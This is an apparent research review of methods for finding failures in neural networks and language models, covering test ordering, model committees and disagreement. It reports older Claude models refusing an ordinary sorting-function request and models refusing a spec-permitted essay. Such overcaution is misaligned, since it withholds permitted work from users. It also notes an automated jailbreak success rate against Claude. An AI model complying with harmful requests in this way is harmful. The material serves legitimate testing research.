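In September 2026, Li and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison, which used six pools of data. Four contained images (clothing in Fashion-MNIST, animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, house numbers in SVHN, and 100 classes of photographs in ImageNet-100), and two contained text (news articles in AGNews and encyclopedia entries in DBPedia). The target classifiers' accuracy ranged from 80% on CIFAR-10 to 99% on DBPedia.

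Each pool came in three versions. The first was the original test set. The second contained corrupted inputs, with blur, noise or weather effects in the images and typing errors or wrong autocorrections in the texts. The third, half-adversarial version combined unaltered inputs with an equal number that an attack algorithm had modified to make the target fail.

Li and colleagues compared 23 existing methods with their own, DuFP, which uses a weighted sum of two scores. Ambiguity measures how close the runner-up class came to being the target's prediction. Atypicality measures how far the input is from training examples of the predicted class, and gets a fifth of the total weight in most of the pools. If the target mistakes an oddly lit truck for a car, ambiguity may be low because the target's internal representation of the image is closer to cars than to anything else. But atypicality is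 high if that representation is also far from every car in the training data.

The table gives the APFD of five orderings on the original test set, followed by the APFD on the half-adversarial version.

| Ordering | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet-100 | AGNews | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 84 → 52 | 77 → 50 | 89 → 50 | 87 → 84 | 85 → 76 | 91 → 83 |
| PRIMA (mutated models and inputs) | 85 → 59 | 70 → 56 | 82 → 59 | not run | not run | not run |
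| Most neurons activated first | 32 → 63 | 46 → 55 | 67 → 69 | 68 → 67 | 52 → 43 | 28 → 25 |
| Most new neurons activated first | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 51 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 51 → 50 |
| DuFP | 87 → 67 | 79 → 56 | 91 → 66 | 87 → 85 | 86 → 76 | 96 → 85 |

DuFP had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 settings and the second highest in the other four. Among the older methods, simple ones did well. Entropy had an average rank of 5.8, and none of the more elaborate older methods ranked better, though many of them use the training data or need far more computation.

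Of the methods compared here, PRIMA (Wang et al., 2021) comes closest to using a committee. It makes many slightly changed copies ("mutants") of both the target and the input, and learns from labelled examples which patterns of change in the outputs indicate an error. On the original test sets, it beat DeepGini, a formula that needs only the target's probabilities, by about two points on Fashion-MNIST and lost by six or seven on the other two pools. On corrupted images, it nearly tied with DeepGini on Fashion-MNIST and scored lower on the others. PRIMA's mutants therefore gave no consistent advantage over DeepGini on non-adversarial inputs. PRIMA took between 32 and 71 minutes to rank a pool, while DeepGini took less than a tenth of a second.

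### Why attacked images change the order

On three of the half-adversarial sets, DeepGini fell to roughly the level of a random order, seven or eight points behind PRIMA. Putting the images with the most active neurons first also overtook DeepGini.

The attacks can make the target confidently wrong. An attack algorithm typically uses the target's own weights to find small pixel changes that move its prediction towards a wrong class. Some algorithms stop as soon as the label changes, but others continue up to a fixed limit of distortion, and the target may then give the wrong class a probability of 99%. DeepGini would give that image a score of about 0.02, the same as for a correct answer with equal confidence.

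Suppose a pool contains 500 unaltered images, of which the target gets 40 wrong, and 500 attacked images, all of which it gets wrong. On average, an ordinary error might have higher uncertainty than 90% of the correct answers, and an attacked image higher uncertainty than only 47% of them. The AUROC over all 540 errors would then be 0.50. Uncertainty would still separate ordinary errors from correct answers as well as it would without the attacked images, but ordinary errors would make up only 7% of the failures and so have little effect on the AUROC.

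Because 54% of this pool fails, even a perfect order would have an APFD of only 73. The higher failure rate therefore explains part of every method's fall from the original test sets to the half-adversarial ones. It doesn't explain DeepGini's fall to about 50, the APFD of a random order at any failure rate.

Mutation may help because it tests the stability of an answer rather than the target's confidence in it. The target may classify an attacked image with 99% confidence, yet give a different answer after a slight change to the image or the network. But PRIMA changes both and also learns from labels, so we can't attribute its lead on these sets to the model variants alone.

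The neuron coverage ordering that did well starts with the images that activate the most neurons, even if they all activate the same ones, so its success is not a win for even coverage. The version that tries to spread tests by choosing the image that activates the most new neurons scored about 50 throughout. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacks happen to activate rarely used internal states, in which case the successful ordering was detecting signs of tampering.

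Another coverage measure also seems to detect attacks rather than errors. It divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many sections an image reaches. Putting the images with the highest counts first gave an APFD of 27 on the half-adversarial version of Fashion-MNIST, 34 on that of CIFAR-10 and 28 on that of SVHN, all far below chance. Reversing an order turns an APFD of x into 100 − x, so putting the lowest counts first would have scored 73, 66 and 72, better than every method in the comparison. Attacked images presumably reach fewer sections because they push many neurons outside their training range. On the original test sets, the reversed order would have scored about 50, which is about the same as chance.

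A tester without labels also wouldn't know whether to start with the most active images or the least active. Starting with the most active was the better order on SVHN, where it scored 67, but the worse one on the original Fashion-MNIST set, where it scored 32.

DeepGini stayed far ahead of the coverage orderings on the half-adversarial versions of ImageNet-100 and the two text pools. On ImageNet-100, the attacks seem to have been less successful. DuFP's APFD of 85 is possible only if no more than about 30% of that pool failed, so at most about half of the attacked images fooled the target. The text attacks replace words in a sentence and generally stop once the label changes, so they would tend to leave the input just past the decision boundary, where the target is still uncertain.

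The network's confidence in its wrong answers thus matters more than whether the inputs were attacked. When Feng and colleagues added 39,705 attacked digits to the 10,000 originals, DeepGini scored 0.991, slightly higher than without them. The network got the attacked digits wrong, but it must have been less sure of almost all of them than of the digits it got right.

### Committees of training checkpoints

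A developer who saves copies of a network during training gets a committee at no extra training cost. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, used such checkpoints to rank tests. The target is the final checkpoint, and the score measures how far the predictions of the earlier ones lie from its own. For an input x and K selected checkpoints,

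variability(x) = (1/K) Σₘ ½ Σ꜀ |pₘ(c) − p(c)|,

where pₘ(c) is the probability that checkpoint m gives to class c and p(c) is the target's. If the target gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and one checkpoint gives them 0.6 and 0.4, that checkpoint contributes 0.3.

The full method, NCIP, adds two steps. The first selects 30 checkpoints from the last 90% of training that vary in how evenly the network's internal directions for the different classes are spread. The spread tends to become more even late in training, which is called neural collapse. The second step adds a measure of the target's own uncertainty, based on the gap between its two highest probabilities (its margin).

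Liu and colleagues tested 14 networks on five image datasets and two text datasets, with accuracies from 55% to 99%. They measured each test order by RAUC, which is the area under the curve of failures found against tests run, divided by the area for a perfect order, which runs all the failing inputs first. A perfect order scores 1. A random order scores about 0.5 for a very accurate network, and 0.65 for one that gets 45% of its inputs wrong. The table gives the average over the 14 networks.

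| Ranking | Average RAUC over the whole pool |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.556 |
| Dropout | 0.709 |
| DeepGini | 0.883 |
| Checkpoint variability alone | 0.885 |
| Variability plus the target's margin | 0.888 |
| Variability across the selected checkpoints | 0.903 |
| NCIP (selected checkpoints plus margin) | 0.909 |

NCIP scored highest on 13 of the 14 networks, and its lead over each of the 12 other methods was statistically significant. But disagreement among checkpoints was by itself no better than DeepGini. Most of the improvement came from selecting the checkpoints, and more than half of that gain came from one network, a film-review classifier whose RAUC rose from 0.715 to 0.851.

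On that network, entropy, DeepGini and the margin each scored 0.725. Reviews are either positive or negative, so all three measures depend only on the larger of the target's two probabilities and rank the reviews identically. No other formula based only on that probability could separate two reviews with the same value. A committee of checkpoints can, because the checkpoints' answers may have stayed the same on one review and changed on the other.

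A tester who can get only 500 verdicts cares more about the start of the list. Over the first 500 tests, NCIP averaged 0.70, DeepGini 0.65 and a random order 0.16. NCIP scored highest on nine of the 14 networks. Its advantage is therefore somewhat larger over the first 500 tests than over the whole pool. Liu and colleagues do not report how much of that advantage the checkpoints would give without the margin.

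They also counted kinds of failure, treating each pair of correct class and predicted class as one kind. On one network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, NCIP found 374 kinds with a budget of 5% of the pool and DeepGini 360. Checkpoint variability alone found only 260, although it ranked errors about as well as DeepGini overall. Selecting the checkpoints raised the number to 350.

In the tests with attacks, Liu and colleagues used six image classifiers and a pool of only attacked images, about 80% of which fooled the target on average. Over the whole pool, DeepGini scored 0.895 and NCIP 0.937, compared with 0.834 for a random order. TDPR scored highest, at 0.946. Like NCIP, it follows how the network's answers change during training, but it needs labelled examples to learn from. The attacks used the final network's weights, so an earlier checkpoint may still have recognised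 some of the images, which would explain why NCIP and TDPR did well.

This advantage disappeared within the first 500 tests, where DeepGini scored 0.964, NCIP 0.962 and TDPR 0.966. When 80% of the pool fails, no method can have a lift above 1.25, and a ranking that starts with the least certain images already comes close to that limit.

Other kinds of variants did much worse. Dropout did worse than a random order on both CIFAR-100 networks, scoring 0.49 and 0.51 against 0.56. EffiMAP, which slightly alters both the network and the input, scored lower than DeepGini on all ten image classifiers when the images were unaltered. Switching off or altering parts of a network can change right answers as well as wrong ones, so the results depend heavily on how the tester makes the variants.

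All these committees consist of versions of the target itself. Neither Li and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues included separately trained networks, whose errors would probably overlap less with the target's. Small differences between the methods also deserve caution, because in both studies, and in the one by Feng and colleagues, the researchers' own method performed best.

### Mutants of a stand-in

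Methods based on checkpoints or mutants of the target need the target's weights, which a tester of somebody else's model usually lacks. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, tried to avoid this requirement by building the committee from a stand-in, a small network they trained to imitate the target using only the target's answers. In each round, they altered some of the training images, kept those on which the stand-in and the target disagreed, and trained the stand-in on them.

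They then made at least 100 mutants of the stand-in, for example by adding random noise to its weights. They prioritized attacked images that many mutants classified differently from the original stand-in. To save computation, they stopped running mutants on an image once a statistical test gave a clear result either way. The targets were two types of network, each trained on handwritten digits and on clothing images. These targets failed on 25% to 42% of the attacked images.

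Rahman and Eisty report that their method finds more failures than its rivals and finds them sooner, but their results do not support the second claim. Across 24 combinations of target, attack and mutation type, the method's APFD, a measure of how early failures are found, was between 0.494 and 0.505. This is chance level on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepGini also scored about 0.5.

The evidence that it finds more failures is weak too. Rahman and Eisty report test-relative coverage, which is the number of failures found divided by the most that the selected set could contain. Their method often scored above 0.9, but random selection usually scored between 0.77 and 0.97. If the selected sets had been small, random selection would have scored close to the failure rate, which was between 0.25 and 0.42. For random selection to score 0.87, for example, the set must contain about 87% of the pool, and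 at that size almost any method will find most of the failures.

Selecting inputs with the mutants beat random selection in 16 of the 24 combinations. In one of these, it scored 0.947 against 0.871, only 1.09 times as high. Two of the scores reported for other methods exceed 1, which is impossible under the definition, so the calculations may also contain errors. A fairer trial would give every method the same small budget, such as 5% of the pool, and count the failures each one finds.

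## Does it find more failures in language models?

Choosing prompts where models disagree probably does find more failures, but the evidence is less direct than for classifiers. In the largest study, judges objected to models' answers far more often on these prompts than on random prompts from the same pool. But the judges were checking whether answers followed a written policy, and people can often disagree about that. The published results also combine five models, whereas a tester usually wants to know about one.

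For language models used as classifiers, the findings resemble those for images. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) examined 17 models that classify code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Scores based on the tested model's own uncertainty helped find failures early, although the results varied widely between tasks and models. The study did not test committees, and it left out models that write code or text because a written answer doesn't come with one probability for each possible label.

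### Prompts that set one value against another

Zhang and colleagues wanted to find faults in model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's specification, models should assume that users have good intentions but should also restrict dangerous help, and the two principles can conflict in a single request. If the specification doesn't settle the conflict, models trained to follow it may resolve it differently, so disagreement between models should show where the specification is unclear.

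Zhang and colleagues began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs from it. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that made the two values compete, then two more versions that each pushed hard towards one of the values. Removing refusals and incomplete attempts left more than 410,000 prompts. In one, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph, without any caveats, promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

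Twelve models answered the prompts: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. The newest were Claude 4 Opus, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and all four now have successors.

Asking a model to score the answers directly gave inconsistent numbers, so Claude 4 Opus first wrote a rubric for each prompt, describing seven ways of answering, from 0 (extremely opposed to a value) to 6 (extremely in favour of it). A model then matched each answer to the closest rubric entry. Each answer received a score for each of the two values, and the prompt's disagreement score was the larger of the two standard deviations.

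Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation can't exceed half the gap between the highest and lowest numbers, so at least two models must be three or more points apart. One model might strongly favour a value that another opposes. If six models score 5 and the other six score 2, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5.

To test whether disagreement between models indicated real problems, the researchers checked answers from the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, then the only detailed one available to the public. They drew 1,000 prompts at random from each of three sets. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) used the specification to classify each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer was flagged if a majority of the judges classified it as non-compliant or ambiguous.

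| Source of the 1,000 prompts | Judges flagged at least one of the five models | Judges flagged all five |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Disagreement among the OpenAI models led to a 4.6-fold increase in the share of prompts on which judges flagged all five. That figure compares about 51 prompts with 11, so random variation alone makes values from roughly 2.4 to 8.8 plausible, but the increase itself is very unlikely to be due to chance.

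Zhang and colleagues also grouped prompts by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. Judges flagged all five models on 0.7% of prompts in the group with the least disagreement and on 9.7% in the group with the most. The researchers describe the groups as parts of the high-disagreement set, but 0.7% is below the rate for the whole pool, so the group with the least disagreement may include prompts below the set's threshold.

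The high-disagreement set contains only roughly 30% of the prompts on which judges would flag all five models. At a rate of 5.1%, that is about 1,340 of the set's 26,295 prompts, compared with about 4,500 in the whole pool, where the rate is 1.1%. Some of the others are missing from the set only because Zhang and colleagues removed near-duplicates with the weighted k-center method.

### How far the flags support the conclusion

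Part of the increase in the first column of results, from 23.9% to 82.1%, comes simply from the models giving different answers. Suppose any given answer has a 10% chance of being flagged. The chance of at least one flag is 10% if all five models give the same answer and 41% if they give five unrelated answers, even though each model's own chance of being flagged is still 10%.

The second column avoids this problem. In the same example, variety reduces the chance that judges flag all five answers from 10% to 0.001%. If choosing prompts by disagreement only made the answers more varied, the rate of unanimous flags should have fallen, but it rose. The prompts that models disagreed on must also have been harder to answer in a way the judges found acceptable.

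Together, the two columns limit what the yield for a single target can be, though neither gives it directly. On random prompts, judges flagged between one and four models 22.8% of the time. Even if they flagged four each time, they flagged the average OpenAI model on only 19.3% of the prompts. On prompts where the OpenAI models disagreed, the average was at least 20.5%, even if judges flagged just one model in each such case. Both assumptions are extreme, and if judges typically flagged two models in these cases, the averages would be about 10% and 36%, a lift of 3.5. The average model therefore almost certainly had a higher yield in the high-disagreement region, though the exact lift is unknown.

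That increase is relative to other difficult prompts. Zhang and colleagues built the whole pool to make values conflict, so even their random sample differs from a random sample of ordinary requests. The results don't show how much of the benefit would remain if a tester applied the same committee to the 10,000 prompts sent by her chatbot's users.

They also leave open whether the tester needs a committee. About two thirds of the pool were requests rewritten to push towards one value. If pushy requests both make the models disagree and lead to bad answers, the tester could find many of the same failures by choosing those requests directly, without running other models. Comparing the two methods would show how much disagreement adds.

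The failure percentages are uncertain because the three judges agreed only moderately on their verdicts. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omissions.

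The voting rule also has a large effect. In the group with the most disagreement, judges flagged all five models on 9.7% of prompts under the majority rule, and on 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer. This difference is larger than the one between random and high-disagreement prompts in the table.

If judges made mistakes at the same rate everywhere, the measured lift would usually be smaller than the true lift. But mistakes that are more common in the high-disagreement region could create a lift where none exists. Suppose the target fails on 1% of prompts both inside and outside the region, but the judges wrongly flag 10% of its acceptable answers inside and 2% outside. The apparent failure rates would be 10.9% and 3.0%, a lift of 3.7. Such a difference in judges' error rates is plausible here, because the judges may also read the rules differently on requests that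 divide twelve models.

Human checks would help measure this effect. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compared an automated judge with human labels in another setting, and people confirmed 81.1% of the failures the judge reported. A tester would need this figure separately for high-disagreement prompts and random prompts, since a single average could hide the difference.

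Two other choices make the flags harder to interpret. The published rates combine "non-compliant" with "ambiguous", so they include cases where the specification is unclear as well as cases where a model broke it. All three judges also belonged to the twelve-model committee, and one of them, o3, was among the five OpenAI models, so it judged its own answers.

### A faulty model or a faulty specification

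Zhang and colleagues argue that when five varied answers are all correctly judged to break the rules, the rules are probably at fault, because a clear specification would normally permit at least one of them. In one of their examples, helping the user breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions, so no answer complies with both.

Finding a conflict between rules is useful to whoever writes the specification, but it is different from finding a fault in one model. If a chatbot breaks a rule because following it would break another, retraining the chatbot to follow the first rule more closely will make it break the second more often. The developer would have to change the rules first.

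Unanimous flags could also occur because all five models learned the same bad habit, since they came from one developer and probably had similar training. Zhang and colleagues discuss individual prompts but don't count how many unanimous flags come from the specification and how many from the models.

Models can also violate the specification when they all behave alike. When a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good, all the OpenAI models refused. Judges found that this broke the specification's instructions to present any point of view and to treat no topic as off limits. A tester who looked only at disagreements would have missed this case.

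Outliers are more useful to someone testing a single model. Zhang and colleagues called an answer an outlier if its score differed by at least four points from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, Grok 4 recommended one, which most developers would call a failure. At the other extreme, three older Claude models wouldn't just write a short sorting function, because the user had mentioned that it was for an assignment.

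These examples suggest that a model's outliers can reveal both where it is too permissive and where it is too strict. But they are selected examples, and the study gives no failure rate for outliers as a group. An outlier may also be the only good answer, especially when the target model is better than the rest of the committee.

### Spreading prompts apart

A tester can pick prompts that differ from one another without using a committee. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (*Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, 2025) tried this on prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with gaps for the user's input. An email-writing application, for example, might insert each invitation and the user's reply into the same template.

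The researchers used 46 templates from two collections of language tasks, testing GPT-4o-mini on one collection and GPT-4o on the other. Their method follows adaptive random testing, so it favours inputs far from those already tested. They compared it with testing inputs in random order.

Their most successful distance for this method relies on file compression. If two texts have much in common, a compressor needs little extra space to store both. Write C(x) for the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) for the compressed length of the two texts together. The normalised compression distance is

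(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they compress to 130 bytes together, the distance between them is 30/120, or 0.25. If they compress to 210 bytes together, the distance is 110/120, or 0.92. The method works on any text, including strings of brackets, for which embeddings of meaning may not be much use.

The table gives APFD for four tasks and the average over all 46.

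| Task | Random order | Compression distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 48.3 | 82.6 | 48.7 |
| Counting objects | 50.6 | 60.3 | 26.1 |
| Classifying encyclopedia entries | 50.1 | 51.9 | 66.6 |
| Logic puzzles with three objects | 49.9 | 35.6 | 45.5 |
| Average of 46 tasks | 49.9 | 53.5 | 50.2 |

Compression distance raised the average by a statistically significant 3.6 points, or about 7%. It still did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 tasks. Embedding distance and a distance based on pairs of neighbouring characters or words gave no significant improvement.

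The small average gain fits the earlier argument that spacing mostly changes how regularly a tester finds each cluster of failures and does little to increase the total number found. The large differences between tasks probably arise because a rule that seeks distant inputs tends to choose unusual ones early, and these may be harder or easier than the rest. On object counting, selecting by embedding distance seems to have put the easier inputs first, but a tester couldn't know this before seeing the verdicts.

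By comparison, Gorbett and Jana measured an AUROC of 0.75 for cross-model perplexity on multiple-choice questions, which would correspond to an APFD of 70 if 20% of the answers were wrong. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different, but it suggests that a good companion model can help a tester locate failures better than distance can.

Yoon and colleagues also changed the method to measure distance only from inputs that the target had passed, so the search could pick prompts close to a known failure. This improved APFD on 32 of the 46 tasks with compression distance, although the average gain was only about 1%. They accepted that the search might find similar failures repeatedly, since several examples of one mistake can help a developer recognise the pattern.

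### Following errors already found

In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) developed stochastic error ascent (SEA) to find gaps in a model's knowledge of Wikipedia. SEA searches for more failures near those it has already found, using 28.8 million paragraphs from 7.1 million pages.

SEA starts with even coverage, taking 40 paragraphs from across 13 broad categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rephrases them, producing 25 questions per paragraph. If the target model gets more than half of them wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error". For each source error, SEA finds the 50 most similar remaining paragraphs, then draws the next batch of 40 at random from all the paragraphs it found. It drops a source error if the paragraphs found from it have low error rates. After 20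 rounds, the target has answered 20,000 questions.

Song and colleagues compared SEA with two other automated methods on eight models. SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, a method that has a language model invent tasks from its own knowledge. But Automated Capability Discovery counts each failed task as an error, while SEA counts each paragraph on which the target got most questions wrong, so the ratio is little evidence of which method is better at finding failures.

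The comparison with AutoBencher, which retrieves pages on a chosen topic to build a difficult test, is fairer because both methods produced about 2,000 questions for each model. On average, the models got 38% of SEA's questions wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's, a ratio of 1.27. The gap was widest for DeepSeek-V3, at 42% against 26%, and narrowest for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, at three percentage points each.

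Song and colleagues also ran a version of SEA that picked its paragraphs at random, a baseline that neither rival provides. For the four models they tried, the random version's cumulative error rate barely rose over the 20 rounds, while SEA's climbed steeply at first and then levelled off. This is good evidence that a language model's factual errors cluster by subject, so one error helps predict others.

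SEA depends on automatic marking. GPT-4o writes each question from a paragraph that contains the answer, so a program can mark the target's choice immediately. Five students checked 1,000 of the questions and found that the paragraphs supported all the answers. The tester with 500 human verdicts couldn't run 20,000 questions, but she could use SEA's approach in small batches. Unlike SEA, disagreement between models can guide her before she has any verdicts, and it may lead her to subjects where SEA's random start found nothing.

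Many of the failures SEA finds may also share a cause. If the target model has little information about one singer, paragraphs about that singer's albums, tours and awards may all become source errors.

A search can also use errors to write new questions. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) gave a question-writing model earlier questions with the target's answers and reasoning, then asked it to guess a weakness and write questions to test the guess. Seeing the target's reasoning led to harder legal problems than seeing only which answers were wrong, but the reasoning generally didn't help with questions designed to provoke false claims.

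They also tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet comply with 50 harmful requests, showing the attacking model examples of attacks that had worked before. They succeeded on 16 requests (32%), compared with 6 (12%) for PAIR, an existing automated method. With counts this small, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

*ProEval* (2026) compares active search with random generation more clearly, and on a newer model, GPT-5. On questions in the style of StrategyQA, which require several unstated steps of reasoning, GPT-5 failed 18.9% of those produced by active search and 5.1% of those generated at random, a lift of 3.7. The advantage was greatest for the strongest models. This is consistent with the limit on lift when a model already fails often on random questions, since its failure rate then has less room to multiply.

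These searches show that targeted selection can find more failures in language models than random selection, but none of them measures disagreement between models. A fair test of selecting inputs by disagreement would have to compare it with other kinds of targeted selection as well as with random selection.

### Comparing two models on ordinary prompts

Some researchers compare models on ordinary requests instead of searching for difficult ones. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected two models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. They wanted to find general differences in behaviour, such as those from fine-tuning.

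Researchers tested two ways of finding differences between two models' answers. In the first, a language model describes the differences between each pair of answers, and the method groups similar descriptions into hypotheses. The second feeds the answers to another model and uses a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into recognisable features. It then finds the features that appear more often in one model's answers than in the other's. A judge checks the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

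One comparison involved a small Qwen model and a copy that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods found that the copy gave harmful advice. The first method's version of this hypothesis named the right model every time the behaviour appeared, but the behaviour appeared on only 3.4% of the new prompts, or about 17 of 500. A tester who read 50 random pairs of answers would have had an 18% chance of seeing no examples of it.

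That looks like a good case for reading the pairs that disagree most, but the disagreement score would have to ignore length. The copy's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with the original's 496, so any score sensitive to length would have been high for nearly every prompt. The harmful advice would then have been hard to find among hundreds of harmless short answers.

Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found mostly differences in style. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and used more mathematical notation. They also looked for the tokens on which the models' probabilities differed most, and again found mainly formatting differences. Two good chatbots may therefore differ constantly on ordinary prompts without either one failing.

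Both methods missed the intended change in a third case, a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Few of the WildChat prompts could bring out that assumption, and even those seldom did. Better-chosen prompts might have exposed the difference, which is a reason to generate prompts around a suspected problem, as Zhang and colleagues did with conflicting values.

Kempf and colleagues compared the two methods, and neither was clearly better overall. They didn't compare selected prompts with a random sample or count failures, so their results don't show how many more failures a tester would find by choosing prompts where models disagree. The results do show that even coverage of ordinary requests can find a fairly common side effect but miss a rare one.

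### Equal budgets

The most useful evidence would come from a study that chose inputs for one current language model both by disagreement and at random, judged the same number of responses from each method, and counted the failures. A brief search of recent preprints found no study designed to do this. Zhang and colleagues come close by using equal samples, but they tested five older models and relied on contested verdicts.

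The nearest recent work is on agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tasks from ten benchmarks, along with a baseline that uses other agents' results. Their most successful approach to finding failures early has a language model read each task and estimate its difficulty, without running the agent being tested.

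On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, agents failed 53.0% of the 100 tasks this approach selected and 27.4% of 100 randomly selected tasks, a lift of 1.9. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 failed 91.7% of the selected tasks and 64.5% of the random ones, a lift of 1.4 when the maximum possible was 1.55. Forms of even coverage did best at estimating an agent's overall success rate. Taking tasks from different categories in turn gave the lowest typical error on five of the ten benchmarks.

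The additional baseline, Historical Mid-Range, amounts to a disagreement score. It puts first the tasks whose solve rate among the other agents is closest to 50%, which gives the same order as ranking tasks by the variance of those agents' results. Asgari and colleagues adapted it from a method for ranking agents. It suits that purpose better than finding failures because it puts the tasks that nearly every agent fails towards the end.

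A tester who already has verdicts on other agents should therefore use those agents' failure rates directly. Disagreement is more useful when the tester has other models' outputs but no verdicts on them, as with the 10,000 prompts.

Other studies use a fixed number of labels on inputs where language models disagree, but they do so to choose the best model. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) and *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) both include baselines that select inputs by disagreement or low agreement. This suits their aim because a question that two models answer identically can't show which is better. But a method may identify the best model quickly and still miss most of that model's failures.

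*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also compares targeted and uniform sampling at equal budgets, but for estimating performance. With 70 labels, targeted sampling reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to 28%. This gain in precision doesn't imply that the sample contained more failures.

Any comparison that did count failures would need reliable verdicts, because targeting regions where models disagree can select inputs where the reference answer is wrong as well as inputs where the model is wrong. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) examined 45 short film-review extracts for which a large model had given the recorded label a probability below 0.7%, and found that the label was wrong for 75% of them. A tester who trusted the recorded labels would have wrongly reported about 34 model failures. Before comparing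 targeting with even coverage, testers should have people recheck some of the failures found by each.

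## Which failures does disagreement miss?

A disagreement score can mislead the tester in two ways. If every committee member gives the same wrong answer, the score is zero and the prompt never reaches the oracle. If the members give different answers that are all acceptable, the score is high and testing the prompt wastes a verdict. She will notice the wasted verdicts because the oracle keeps accepting answers she expected it to reject, but she could finish all 500 tests without learning that her chatbot and its companions fail on the same prompts.

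### Programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into shared failures long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs from the same specification, and a system runs them all and follows the majority. This should make the system far more reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

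Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that had to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

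Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers.

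A tester who compares only two programs can also miss failures they share. Version 8 failed on 323 inputs, and version 20 failed on all of them. If their wrong outputs matched, a tester who checked version 8 against version 20 would have found none of version 8's failures, even though version 20 was right more than 99.9% of the time. Any of the six programs that never failed would have exposed all 323. So would a committee of all 27, because on each input at least 19 programs were right. The overlap may overstate the problem, since an error in any of an output's 241 parts counted as a failure, and two programs that failed on the same input may still have disagreed.

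Comparing two programs can still reveal a fault they share if it makes one fail on more inputs than the other. Two programs did not handle one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. As a result, one failed on 231 inputs and the other on 37 of the same inputs. Comparing them would reveal the first program's mistake on the remaining 194 inputs, and correcting it would turn the second program's 37 failures into disagreements. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, reports that faults with identical effects were very rare in these programs and that partial overlap was much more common. This is less helpful for testing a chatbot, because the tester usually can't repair the model used for comparison.

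Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

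Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, so that the variance in difficulty is zero. In one of their examples, two coins each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

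The effect is much larger when a few inputs are far harder than the rest. In an earlier example, each model got 41% of 1,000 hard questions wrong and 1% of the other 9,000, for an overall error rate of 5%. Two such models are both wrong on about 169 questions, compared with 25 if all the questions were equally hard. Five are all wrong on about 12, compared with almost none. Adding more models helps least on the hardest questions. If 95% of models get a question wrong, five models picked at random will all get it wrong 77% of the time.

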